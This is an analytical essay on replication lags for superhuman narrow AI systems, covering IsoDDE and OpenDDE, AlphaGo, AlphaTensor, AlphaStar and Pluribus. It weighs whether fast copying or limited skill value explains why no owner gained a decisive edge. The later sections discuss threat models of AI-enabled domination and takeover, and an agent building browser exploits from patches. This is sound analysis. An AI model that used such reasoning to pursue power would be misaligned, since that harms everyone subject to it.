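On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic released a 27-page report on its Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. The company gave no usable description of the system's design or training, and outsiders cannot run it, even through a server. All the evidence about its performance therefore comes from Isomorphic.

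The company claimed its most striking gain on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that sorts protein–drug pairs by how closely they resemble structures solved before the programs' training cutoff. IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the least similar pairs and AlphaFold 3 on 23.3%, according to the trade-press report *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Drug designers care about these cases because a new drug often has to bind in a way no one has seen before.

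Isomorphic assembled a test set of 334 antibody complexes unlike those in the training data. IsoDDE met the strict high-quality threshold on 39% of them, AlphaFold 3 on 17%, and Boltz-2, the 2025 successor to Boltz-1, on 2%. With 1,000 seeds, IsoDDE reached 59%.

The other two claims concern tasks that AlphaFold 3 does not perform. IsoDDE predicts how strongly a drug molecule will bind to a protein, which a structure alone does not reveal. On one public benchmark, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A leading physics-based method, which needs far more computation and an experimental structure to start from, had a correlation of 0.78. On a second benchmark the two were nearly equal, at 0.73 and 0.72.

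IsoDDE also searches a protein for pockets where a drug could bind, using only the amino acid sequence. Isomorphic Labs (2026) gave the example of cereblon, a protein with one well-known drug pocket. Another group had just found a second pocket by experiment, which is hidden unless a molecule occupies it. IsoDDE located both, but the test was retrospective and the company chose the case. On a full benchmark of hidden pockets, IsoDDE scored only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while P2Rank, a common open tool, scored 0.10.

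### The dispute over private data

Outside scientists took the results seriously. AlQuraishi told *Nature* that IsoDDE was an advance on the scale of an "AlphaFold4", and that its success with unfamiliar drug molecules suggested Isomorphic had done something quite new. But he said the problem was that "we know nothing of the details" (Scientific American reprinted the *Nature* article as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*).

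Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, raised the possibility that the advance came from data that no one else has, in which case rivals could not copy it. He noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' unpublished structures, so outsiders could not tell how much such data had contributed.

Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now leads the non-profit company Boltz, doubted that private data had been essential, since his own team was getting large improvements from public data. He runs a competing project and has reason to hope he is right, but his doubt was based on results, though unpublished ones.

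Isomorphic's answers left both readings open. Its president, Max Jaderberg, credited a combination of computing power, data and algorithms and called the underlying models "profoundly different" from other efforts. He also said the company had built separate versions of IsoDDE with different data sources, some for its pharmaceutical partners. This implies that the version in the report did not contain everything the company has. But according to Scientific American, the company's director of machine learning described a data strategy that included public data, synthetic data and sources it would try to license. Neither of them specified what had gone into the tested version.

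### How Aureka built OpenDDE

Aureka released a preview of OpenDDE, the Open Drug Discovery Engine, on 3 July 2026, less than five months after Isomorphic's report (OpenDDE, 2026). The code, weights and benchmarks are free for commercial use. The developers warn in its documentation that OpenDDE is not yet ready for production (OpenDDE, 2026).

Hua and colleagues enlarged AlphaFold 3's published design because they had never seen IsoDDE's. Each entry in the trunk's table of pair relations holds 384 numbers instead of 128, so that part of the network takes about nine times as much compute to run. The full model has 655 million parameters.

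OpenDDE also adds a stage between the trunk and the network that generates coordinates. AlphaFold 3 treats each ordinary amino acid as a single unit, although the backbone and side chain play different roles when two proteins meet. OpenDDE gives the backbone and side chain separate entries in a new, finer table, which several more layers update before the program places any atoms. A side chain on the antibody can therefore adjust to a particular side chain on the antigen, not only to the whole amino acid.

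Another addition, a training objective, concerns how well two surfaces fit. For a unit *u* on one molecule and a nearby unit *v* on the other, the program computes

*q*_uv = *f*_face · *f*_opp · *f*_gap · *f*_clash

The four factors measure whether the surfaces face each other, whether they point in opposite directions, whether the gap between them is realistic and whether the atoms avoid overlapping. To calculate the second factor, the program estimates the outward direction of each surface, **n**_u and **n**_v, and takes

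*f*_opp = (1 − **n**_u · **n**_v) / 2

Two surfaces pressed flat together have exactly opposite outward directions, so **n**_u · **n**_v is −1 and the factor is 1. The factor is 0.5 if the surfaces meet at a right angle and 0 if they point the same way. Because the four factors are multiplied, one low factor is enough to make the score low. Training penalizes the difference between *q*_uv in the predicted and real structures, so it does not reward a tighter fit than the real molecules have.

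Hua and colleagues published no experiment that removes these additions one at a time, so the effect of the additions is unknown. Much of OpenDDE's gain could come from its size and longer training instead.

The training took six weeks on 400 GPUs and another week on 64 newer ones, or about 414,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly eight times as many as OpenFold's main run used on GPUs of the same generation. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for earlier copies, the training would cost about $830,000. Preparing the data had already taken five weeks on 80 GPUs. A well-funded start-up could afford this, but it is well beyond the budget of most university laboratories.

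Aureka saved much work by using other groups' data. It took its selection of experimental structures from Protenix and large sets of predicted protein structures from the OpenFold3 project. It also used predictions from DeepMind's public AlphaFold database and its recent extension to protein complexes. The team added antibody structures from a public archive and gave them more weight late in training, up to 13% of examples in the final stage.

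All the experimental structures date from before the end of September 2021, the same cutoff as AlphaFold 3. OpenDDE's advantage on antibodies therefore did not come from newer experiments, and it required no private data. This supports Corso's view on antibodies.

### How much of IsoDDE Aureka matched

Hua and colleagues say OpenDDE reaches "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy". No one has run the two programs side by side, so the claim depends on comparing the scores each team reported for its own system. The table compares Isomorphic's figures with the range of OpenDDE's results. Where the test sets differ, it gives each program's success rate divided by AlphaFold 3's on the same test.

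| Task | IsoDDE | OpenDDE |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody–antigen, acceptable, FoldBench | 75.6% | 59.4% to 76.1% |
| Antibody–antigen, high quality, relative to AlphaFold 3 | 2.3 times | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| Drug-like molecules, FoldBench | 76.0% | 55.3% to 60.1% |
| Drug-like molecules, least familiar cases, relative to AlphaFold 3 | 2.1 times | 0.5 times |
| Binding strength | Correlation of 0.73 to 0.85 | Not available |
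| Finding pockets from sequence | Yes | Not available |

Only the first row supports parity, and the result there depends on who ran the test. Tamarind's figure for OpenDDE is half a percentage point above IsoDDE's, a difference of about one interface in 172. Aureka's own figure of 70.0% is more than five points below IsoDDE's, and the KAIST figure is 16 points below. Elsewhere in their paper, Hua and colleagues plot antibody performance against the amount of computation used in training. They show OpenDDE closer to IsoDDE's level than the other programs plotted, but acknowledge a "remaining gap" and expect more computation to bring diminishing returns.

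The second row shows a wider difference. An acceptable prediction finds the right patch of the antigen and roughly the right orientation, but designing an antibody may require the precise positions of the atoms in contact. IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's rate of such high-quality predictions on Isomorphic's 334 complexes. In the KAIST tests, OpenDDE's rate was 29.4% against AlphaFold 3's 24.7% on FoldBench, and 32.2% against 21.6% on 2026ARK-AB. The tests used different complexes, and Isomorphic chose its own, so the gains can be compared only roughly, but they still make it unlikely that OpenDDE fully matches IsoDDE.

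OpenDDE may be capable of more than its scores suggest. Hua and colleagues report that, with hundreds of seeds, it produced at least one acceptable structure for over 90% of FoldBench's antibody interfaces, but it often failed to rank that structure first. A better ranking method could close much of the gap without changing the rest of the program.

OpenDDE does not come close to IsoDDE on drug-like molecules. On the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, it succeeded on 15.6% of the 90 molecules that Jang and colleagues tested, while AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 28.9%. ESMFold2 reached 27.8% and Protenix-v1 21.1%, so none of the open programs in the September 2026 comparison had passed AlphaFold 3 on the problem that most impressed AlQuraishi. Hua and colleagues say they did not optimize for this task. Private data could still explain IsoDDE's lead here, because drug companies' unpublished structures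 largely show proteins with candidate drugs bound to them.

OpenDDE has no counterpart to IsoDDE's prediction of binding strength, and the structures it predicts cannot easily substitute for one. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the output of AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v2, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE could separate antibodies that bind from those that don't, using 4,184 antibody–antigen pairs with experimental results. The output was only partly successful at this. For ranking candidates for the same antigen, the programs' confidence scores for the shape of the antibody itself were more useful than their scores for its predicted contact with the antigen.

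In five months, Aureka copied most of IsoDDE's improvement in finding roughly correct antibody–antigen structures if its own or Tamarind's measurements are right, and perhaps a quarter of it if KAIST's are. Aureka had no access to IsoDDE's method, so it used a different one. The preparation and training it reported would fit into the 12 weeks before the release, so the team could have started after seeing Isomorphic's announcement, but it has not given a start date.

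The short lag is only weak evidence that withholding a method fails to protect it, because Aureka started with AlphaFold 3's published design and two years of open code and data built around it. Without these, Aureka would have needed far longer. This shared base helped least with unfamiliar drug molecules, and there Isomorphic's reported lead over the leading open programs remained seven months after the announcement.

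## What speeds copying up and what slows it down

Outsiders have taken from three days to more than two years to match a superhuman narrow system. The table adds three systems to the Go, chess and protein programs: DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II; DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers); and Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University. Each lag starts at the system's first public demonstration.

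| System | First shown | What the owner disclosed | First near-equal copy | Lag | Evidence of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, at the level that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Papers in January 2016 and October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 26 months | Good: 20–0 against professionals, but no match against AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | October 2017 | Paper, without code or weights | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 to February 2019 | 7 to 16 months | Fair: very similar method and amount of training |
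| AlphaZero in chess | December 2017 | Paper; pseudocode a year later | Leela Chess Zero, May 2019 | 17 months | Fair: beat a stronger Stockfish, on different hardware |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | Talk and abstract; after seven months, paper, code and weights | OpenFold, mid-2022 or later | 18 months or more | Strong: near-identical scores on the same proteins |
| AlphaFold 3 on antibodies | May 2024 | Paper; after six months, code and restricted weights | Protenix-v1, February 2026, or OpenDDE, July 2026 | 21 or 26 months | Developer's own figures for the first, an academic test for the second |
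| IsoDDE on antibodies | February 2026 | Test results only | OpenDDE, July 2026, in part | 5 months at best | Weak: no side-by-side test |
| AlphaStar | January 2019 | Paper | TStarBot-X, November 2020, in part | 22 months at best | Weak: 36 games, with one race on one map |
| Pluribus | July 2019 | Paper and pseudocode, without code | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear |
| AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices | October 2022 | Paper and the algorithm itself | An improved algorithm, October 2022 | 3 days | Exact: anyone can check the algorithm |

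Some of these lags reflect when the owner published its methods more than how hard the system was to copy. AlphaGo's lag was 26 months, but 19 of those passed before DeepMind published the simpler method that Facebook used. The lag also depends on how closely a copy must match the original. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 in six and a half months, a third of the time OpenFold took to match it.

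### Knowing that a result exists

A rival may gain a lot just from learning that something is possible. AlphaTensor provides an unusually clean test of this, because outsiders worked from one of its results knowing only that it existed, and from another knowing its full details.

The standard way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications of individual numbers, or 64 for 4×4 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) announced on 5 October that DeepMind had beaten such records. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications and 5×5 matrices with 96, where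 the previous 5×5 record was 98.

Three days later Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵*, presented a 5×5 algorithm with 95. The two mathematicians, from Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, had already been running a search of their own, which they described in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). Each multiplication in an algorithm has three parts: a sum *a* of entries from the first matrix, a sum *b* of entries from the second, and the entries *c* of the answer to which the product contributes. When two multiplications share a part, the program can rearrange them:

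*a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* + *a* ⊗ *b*′ ⊗ *c*′ = *a* ⊗ (*b* + *b*′) ⊗ *c* + *a* ⊗ *b*′ ⊗ (*c*′ − *c*)

The right side still has two multiplications, so this "flip" doesn't reduce the number by itself. But after many random flips, two multiplications may share both *a* and *b*, and the program can then merge them into one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) reports that the search started from DeepMind's 5×5 algorithm and found a version with fewer multiplications within seconds.

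Kauers and Moosbauer had never tried 4×4 matrices because they thought 49 multiplications was unbeatable. After learning of DeepMind's result, they ran their program from the standard 64-multiplication algorithm, and after a week it had found a different algorithm with 47. Kauers told Quanta Magazine that they could have done this earlier if somebody had told them there was something to find.

For 5×5 matrices, that knowledge was not enough to match AlphaTensor. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) reports that the original flip search got no lower than 97 multiplications from the standard algorithm, one more than AlphaTensor. Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 only by starting from DeepMind's algorithm. The 2023 paper's improved search reached 94 from the standard algorithm, fourteen months after AlphaTensor's announcement.

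Three days is also an extreme case because Kauers and Moosbauer matched only two of AlphaTensor's results, while DeepMind had trained the program on many matrix sizes up to 12×12. In addition, anyone can use a matrix algorithm as soon as it is published, whereas a published AlphaZero game helps a rival much less, because the rival still needs a program that can play the next one.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the episode to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once the first had done it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the same effect operates among AI companies, and gives RoseTTAFold as one example. Another example is the reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1, and several laboratories followed within months. But rivals also had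 hints about the method in both cases, so it is hard to say how much the demonstration alone contributed.

### Published methods, public data and rivals' outputs

A published method saves rivals from searching for a design, but they still have to make it work. Leela Zero's author rebuilt the network in days, but training it took more than two years. The early copies of AlphaFold 3 did much worse than the original on antibodies.

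Copying is also easier when training data is public or can be generated. Go and chess programs generate their own training games, and protein programs learn from a public archive of structures. For StarCraft, outsiders needed human games to imitate and a way for software to control the game. DeepMind and Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher, had jointly built an interface for researchers, so Tencent's AI laboratory could start on its own program, TStarBot-X, without negotiating for one.

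Distillation can replace some of the computation that went into the original, as it did for Stockfish and OpenFold. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training on a stronger language model's outputs reduces the computing needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, and by much more for a single narrow ability. Its evidence includes smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3%. On a graduate-level science test, it scored only 33.8% to R1's 71.5%.

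Narrow systems should therefore be good candidates for distillation, but rivals need a large supply of outputs. The owners of AlphaZero, Pluribus and IsoDDE never offered the public access to them. DeepMind offered access to AlphaFold 3 but forbade rivals from training on its outputs.

### Staff and leaks

People can carry an unpublished method to a rival. Epoch AI mentions gossip between researchers and job moves, such as those from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but points out that researchers also move to the leading laboratories, so the leaders learn from their rivals too. The best-documented move among the narrow systems was between two volunteer projects, when Gary Linscott, a Stockfish author, organized the training of Leela Chess Zero.

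Older industries provide better evidence. In the 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets reached competitors. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and they knew within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail. If a product took three years to develop, rivals would on average know of the project by the halfway point.

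*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which used citations to trace the spread of research, gives much longer times. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But the two studies measure different things. A competitor may understand a product long before citations to the work behind it peak, and a firm has little reason to cite a secret it learned informally.

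If AI laboratories leak information at close to the rate Mansfield found, some rivals have a head start that the replication lag doesn't include. A competitor that hears about a project a year before its first demonstration and matches it six months after the demonstration has had 18 months to work on it.

### Cheaper training and AI agents

The computing power needed to reach a fixed level usually falls after the first success. KataGo overtook Facebook's Go program with about a fiftieth of the GPU time. In matrix multiplication, the 2023 flip search that reached 94 ran on a single CPU thread, whereas AlphaTensor had used a 64-core TPU. A small group that cannot afford to copy a system in the first year may be able to by the third.

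AI agents that write software are now also reducing the labor of copying. In October 2026 a major website for hobbyists who decompile video games announced that it would close. Decompiling a game means turning its machine instructions back into source code that people can read and change. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI now makes such work trivial. *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (VGC, 2026) adds that the site complained of "bad actors" misusing open-source decompilations.

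TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* lists the games GoldenEye and Halo, Adobe's Photoshop and bank mainframe software among the programs that people are reverse-engineering with AI. It attributes the speed of this work partly to having a correct answer to check against. An agent can compile its reconstruction, compare the result with the original program, and keep fixing the differences without human help.

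This method doesn't transfer easily to a system like IsoDDE. Outsiders have no copy of the program to compare with, and most of its ability lies in trained weights, which programming can't recover. Agents are more likely to help write training code from a paper and find mistakes like those that held back the first OpenFold3 preview. They would have saved little work in Go, where programming was a small part of the job, but could save a considerable amount on protein programs, which have many more components.

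Agents may also extract more information from small disclosures. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. It identified the flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

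### AlphaStar: the method without the hardware

StarCraft II gives the clearest evidence of how a shortage of computing power slows copying. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only what is near their own units. AlphaStar made its public debut in January 2019, when it became the first AI system to beat a professional player (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019).

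According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, then improved by playing in a league of programs. Ordinary self-play can go in circles in StarCraft, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. So DeepMind trained some league members, called exploiters, solely to look for weaknesses in the others. Main exploiters attacked the current main programs, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The main programs had to learn to defeat all of them.

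Tencent's team had the published method but much less hardware. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, compare the two projects:

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Playable races | All three | One (Zerg) |
| Maps | Four | One |
| Human games for imitation | 971,000 | 309,571 |
| Network parameters | 139 million | 20 million |
| Main chips | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 V100 GPUs |
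| CPU cores | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Matches running at once | 192,000 | 6,720 |
| Length of training | 44 days | 57 days |

Tencent's system generated new experience at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from it at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate. The team first tried to follow DeepMind's method faithfully at this smaller scale, but the attempt failed. In several runs, the main program settled within days on one of two early attacks and stopped developing other strategies. Han and colleagues suspected that it had explored too few alternatives.

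They got further by supplying some of the variety themselves. They sorted human games by strategy or by type of unit, trained a separate imitator on each group, and used these imitators as starting points for exploiters. They also wrote rules for basic facts of the game, such as which units counter which, so the main program did not have to discover them through millions of matches. For the last 15 days they kept each version of the program close to the one before, which sped up its progress.

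TStarBot-X beat two players of Master rank 11–0 and 13–0, and two of the higher Grandmaster rank 7–0 and 4–1. That is impressive for a run whose GPUs would cost about $400,000 at the $2 an hour assumed for earlier copies. But it could play only one of the three races and, unlike the final AlphaStar, did not have to move a camera around the map to see its units. Tencent also could not give it an official rank, because that would have required Blizzard's permission to use the online league.

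Others kept working on the game. Han and colleagues mention another team's program that used methods similar to AlphaStar's and won some exhibition matches against professionals, though its developers left many details unclear. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites improvements to league training from 2021 and 2024. It is unclear whether any of these programs has matched AlphaStar with all three races.

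OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, needed even more hardware. Han and colleagues say it trained on 1,536 GPUs and 172,800 CPU cores, more than ten times as many of each as Tencent used. It is unclear whether outsiders have rebuilt OpenAI Five at full strength. Any group that tried around 2020 would have needed a large company's resources or, like Tencent's team, better methods than the published ones.

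### Pluribus: a cheap system with no known copy

Computing costs can't explain any delay in copying Pluribus, which in July 2019 became the first program to beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Facebook AI (2019) reported that Pluribus trained in eight days on one 64-core server, which would cost less than $150 to rent, and that it played on two ordinary processors. It won about five big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands over 10,000 hands.

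Pluribus learned by playing poker against copies of itself. After each hand, it calculated how much better or worse every other action would have done at each decision, and added the result to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then chose actions with high regret more often. In the simplest version of this rule, if the regrets are 0 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, the program next calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. During play, it also searched a few moves ahead, allowing for any player to switch to one of four strategies afterward.

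The developers published pseudocode for all this but withheld the program. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that they feared its effect on online poker, where superhuman programs could take money from unsuspecting players. Noam Brown, one of the two creators, told Business Insider that this was part of the reason they withheld it.

Rivals would also have lacked much of the know-how. Pluribus included large parts of the technology and code that Tuomas Sandholm's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon had developed over 16 years, and Sandholm's companies held exclusive licenses to that technology. Pseudocode describes the steps of a method but rarely the shortcuts and settings that make the method run quickly and reliably.

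Lack of interest may have slowed copying the most. Brown said the team would "close the books on poker", because this had been the final milestone. Research continued elsewhere, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) found in *OpenHoldem* that a few institutes had made most of the progress and that newcomers had no standard test. To help, they released four strong poker programs and a testing service. *SpinGPT* (2025) still cited Pluribus as the step that took computer poker from two players to many.

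Someone may still have copied Pluribus. Anyone who had built an equally strong bot could use it to play online for money, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Private data and license terms

Private data could be a stronger barrier than any of these, but the systems in the table provide little evidence about it. IsoDDE is the only one that may have depended on such data, and OpenDDE came close to IsoDDE's performance on part of the antibody task without private data. A bank's transaction records or an army's radar recordings would be much harder for a rival to replace.

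License terms have slowed copying without stopping it. AlphaFold 3's terms kept the OpenFold3 team from distilling it, so the team distilled AlphaFold 2. Such terms deter companies and universities that a lawsuit could hurt, but they do little to stop an anonymous copier.

### What imitation cost in older industries

Imitation was already fairly cheap and common in industries that came before AI. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarizes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

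Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had specialized experience that its patents did not disclose.

Patents added little to the cost of imitation. Firms estimated a median increase of 11%, though the figure was about 30% for prescription drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret. DeepMind faced a similar choice between disclosure and secrecy with each paper, although it stood to gain mainly scientific credit from publishing.

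The computing power used to train AI copies, relative to the originals, varies even more widely. If Wu's figure for AlphaZero's Go training is right, Facebook's run used between 0.2 and nearly 2 times as much computing power as the original. KataGo's used a few percent at most. But Mansfield counted the whole cost of imitation, including research, factories and marketing, while these figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI notes that even companies trying to catch up, such as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. Comparing only final runs therefore understates the cost of an AI copy relative to the original.

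Software copiers avoid some of the expenses in Mansfield's total, such as building a manufacturing plant. A team that has trained a chess program can put it online the same day.

### The lag for general models

General-purpose language models offer a rough comparison, though they are not narrow systems. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of benchmarks. That lag is shorter than almost all of those in the table, partly because well-funded companies were already training similar models when each new leader appeared.

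The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. Makers of narrow systems who claim parity on a familiar benchmark could have done the same.

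### The systems nobody counts

The table is a poor sample of superhuman narrow systems in general. It includes only systems that their owners showed to the public, and outsiders are most likely to copy systems that are famous, well described and interesting to researchers. If a trading firm had kept a ten-year lead with an exceptional forecasting program, no list of replication lags would include it, because the firm would not have demonstrated the program publicly or published a paper about it.

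Leaving out systems that nobody has copied yet also makes copying look faster. Suppose rivals copy five of ten systems after 12 months each, and the other five are still exclusive after 60 months. The average lag among the copied systems is 12 months, but the average for all ten will be at least 36. Mansfield partly avoided this problem by choosing his 48 products first and then asking whether anyone had imitated them. For the 14 that nobody had yet imitated, he used the innovating firms' detailed estimates of what imitation would take.

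Secrecy can also make lags look too long. A private Go program such as Tencent's may have reached AlphaGo's level before Facebook's did. If there were hidden copies like this, some famous leads were shorter than they appear. Long leads may still be more common than the public cases suggest, because some original systems may have been kept secret too.

Military systems are probably the largest group of original systems kept secret. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argued that narrow AI would spread quickly between armed forces if it came from commercial research, because rivals could use the same civilian algorithms. Advances that come mainly from defense research are generally harder to imitate, so their first users would keep an advantage for longer. Every system in the table came from civilian research.

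## Two explanations for the missing edge, and what each predicts

No owner of a well-known superhuman narrow system gained a decisive edge. Fast copying by rivals could explain this, and so could the limits of narrow skill. Each explanation depends on several premises, and both can seem to fit the same case.

### The argument from copying

The copying explanation has four premises:

1. A capability gives its owner power over rivals only while the owner is ahead of them.
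2. The owner needs time to turn the capability into power.
3. Rivals caught up before the owner had finished doing so.
4. With a longer lead, the owner would have gained a great deal.

People who cite fast copying often leave out the fourth premise, but the explanation fails without it. If a longer lead would not have given the leader a decisive edge, copying can't be the reason it lacked one.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz argues that military AI based on commercial technology would spread quickly, as railroads did. Railroads let 19th-century armies mass troops faster than ever, but merchants wanted them too, so many countries soon had dense networks and none could easily keep an advantage. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, Horowitz expects the leading armed forces to have systems of roughly equal quality and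 to compete on quantity.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more general version in a guest section of Katja Grace's reading guide. He argues that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so the rest of the world overtakes it. The group usually sells or leases its technology before then, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, if its output had started at about the size of its budget, it would produce $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world output.

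The economist Robin Hanson doubts that large gaps open at all. Grace quotes him on his nine years in AI research: "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". In his view, building a big system is mostly a matter of getting many details right, so no single secret holds a rival back. AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample, because its design was the main thing rivals lacked. That gap closed quickly, partly because DeepMind published the design.

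### The argument from limits

The rival explanation is about what the skill was worth:

1. The skill had little value outside its own domain, or was valuable only in combination with other inputs, such as clinical trials, factories, capital or luck.
2. The system did not supply those inputs, and they set the pace.
3. Even a permanent lead would therefore have yielded little.

Game programs are the clearest case of a skill with little value elsewhere. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Chess and Go players can see every piece at all times, while a general or a chief executive has to act without seeing most of what a rival is doing. AlphaZero's method also needs exact rules to play millions of practice games, and nobody can write such rules for a war or a market.

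In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to far more capable AI. They don't expect AI to take over the world by out-planning people, partly because the future is very hard to predict. A planner that looks 20 moves ahead gains little if an unforeseeable event is likely to upset the plan after five.

A reasonable objection to this comes from *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders. It points out that many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until someone examines their consequences to a certain depth. It gives the reorganization of military supplies as a classic example. If only one side can plan past that depth, it can set traps that the other cannot see. A small improvement in planning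 could then bring a sudden jump in power. This argument is theoretical, though, and it applies only where the planner can predict events well enough to reach the necessary depth.

Other inputs can limit even a plainly useful skill. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an organization that cannot do this to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Horowitz gives the example of Britain's Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used the planes mainly as spotters for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. The Royal Navy lost its advantage because its rivals found the best use for the invention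 faster.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, also suggest that a scientific tool that makes good predictions from an incorrect theory could slow science down, because researchers would keep the theory for longer. Pruet and colleagues quote this suggestion and contrast it with the hope of Microsoft's chief executive to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They think the case for a large acceleration is getting stronger, but say there are still very few measurements.

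Even an enormous advantage may not give a state control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. These wars are only loose evidence about AI, since a country may lose because it is unwilling to use all its power, but they do count against the assumption that a large enough technological lead automatically brings domination.

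### Comparing the lead with the conversion time

Suppose an owner has an exclusive lead of *L* months and needs *C* months to convert the capability into something useful. If exclusive use is then worth *v* a month, the owner's exclusive gain is roughly

*v* × (*L* − *C*) if *L* is longer than *C*, and otherwise zero.

If the owner starts work on the day of the first public demonstration, *L* is the replication lag. If the owner starts earlier, *L* also includes the months between that start and the demonstration.

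For AlphaFold 2, *L* was seven and a half months from the announcement, or about a year from the contest predictions. Drug development commonly takes ten years or more. With *L* = 12 months and *C* = 120 months, the owner falls 108 months short of any exclusive use, so the copying explanation seems to fit very well.

But the limits explanation fits just as well. Suppose DeepMind had kept AlphaFold 2 secret for 15 years, so that *L* was 180 months and the period of exclusive use was 60. Its gain would then depend on *v*, and a predicted structure replaces only one early step in making a drug. If finding the structure took one of the ten years and AlphaFold 2 reduced that to nothing, development would still take nine, because the company would have to choose a target, make the molecule and test it in patients at the usual pace. Saving 10% of the time would be valuable to a drug company, but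 it wouldn't be nearly enough to dominate the industry.

A long conversion time supports both explanations. Ten years of drug development made a one-year lead too short to use, but it would also have held back an owner with no rivals. Separating the explanations requires imagining that the lead lasted indefinitely while everything else stayed the same. Copying explains the missing edge if the owner would then have gained a lot, and the limits explain it if the owner would still have gained little.

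The formula also leaves out the time rivals need for conversion. If the owner and a rival both take ten years to develop a drug, an owner that starts a year earlier also finishes a year earlier, and a patent could turn that year into a long monopoly on that drug. A negative result therefore means only that rivals will have the same tool by the time the owner's product appears. The formula works best where the owner profits directly from using the capability, as a trader does with a better forecast.

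### RAND's model of a lead that grows

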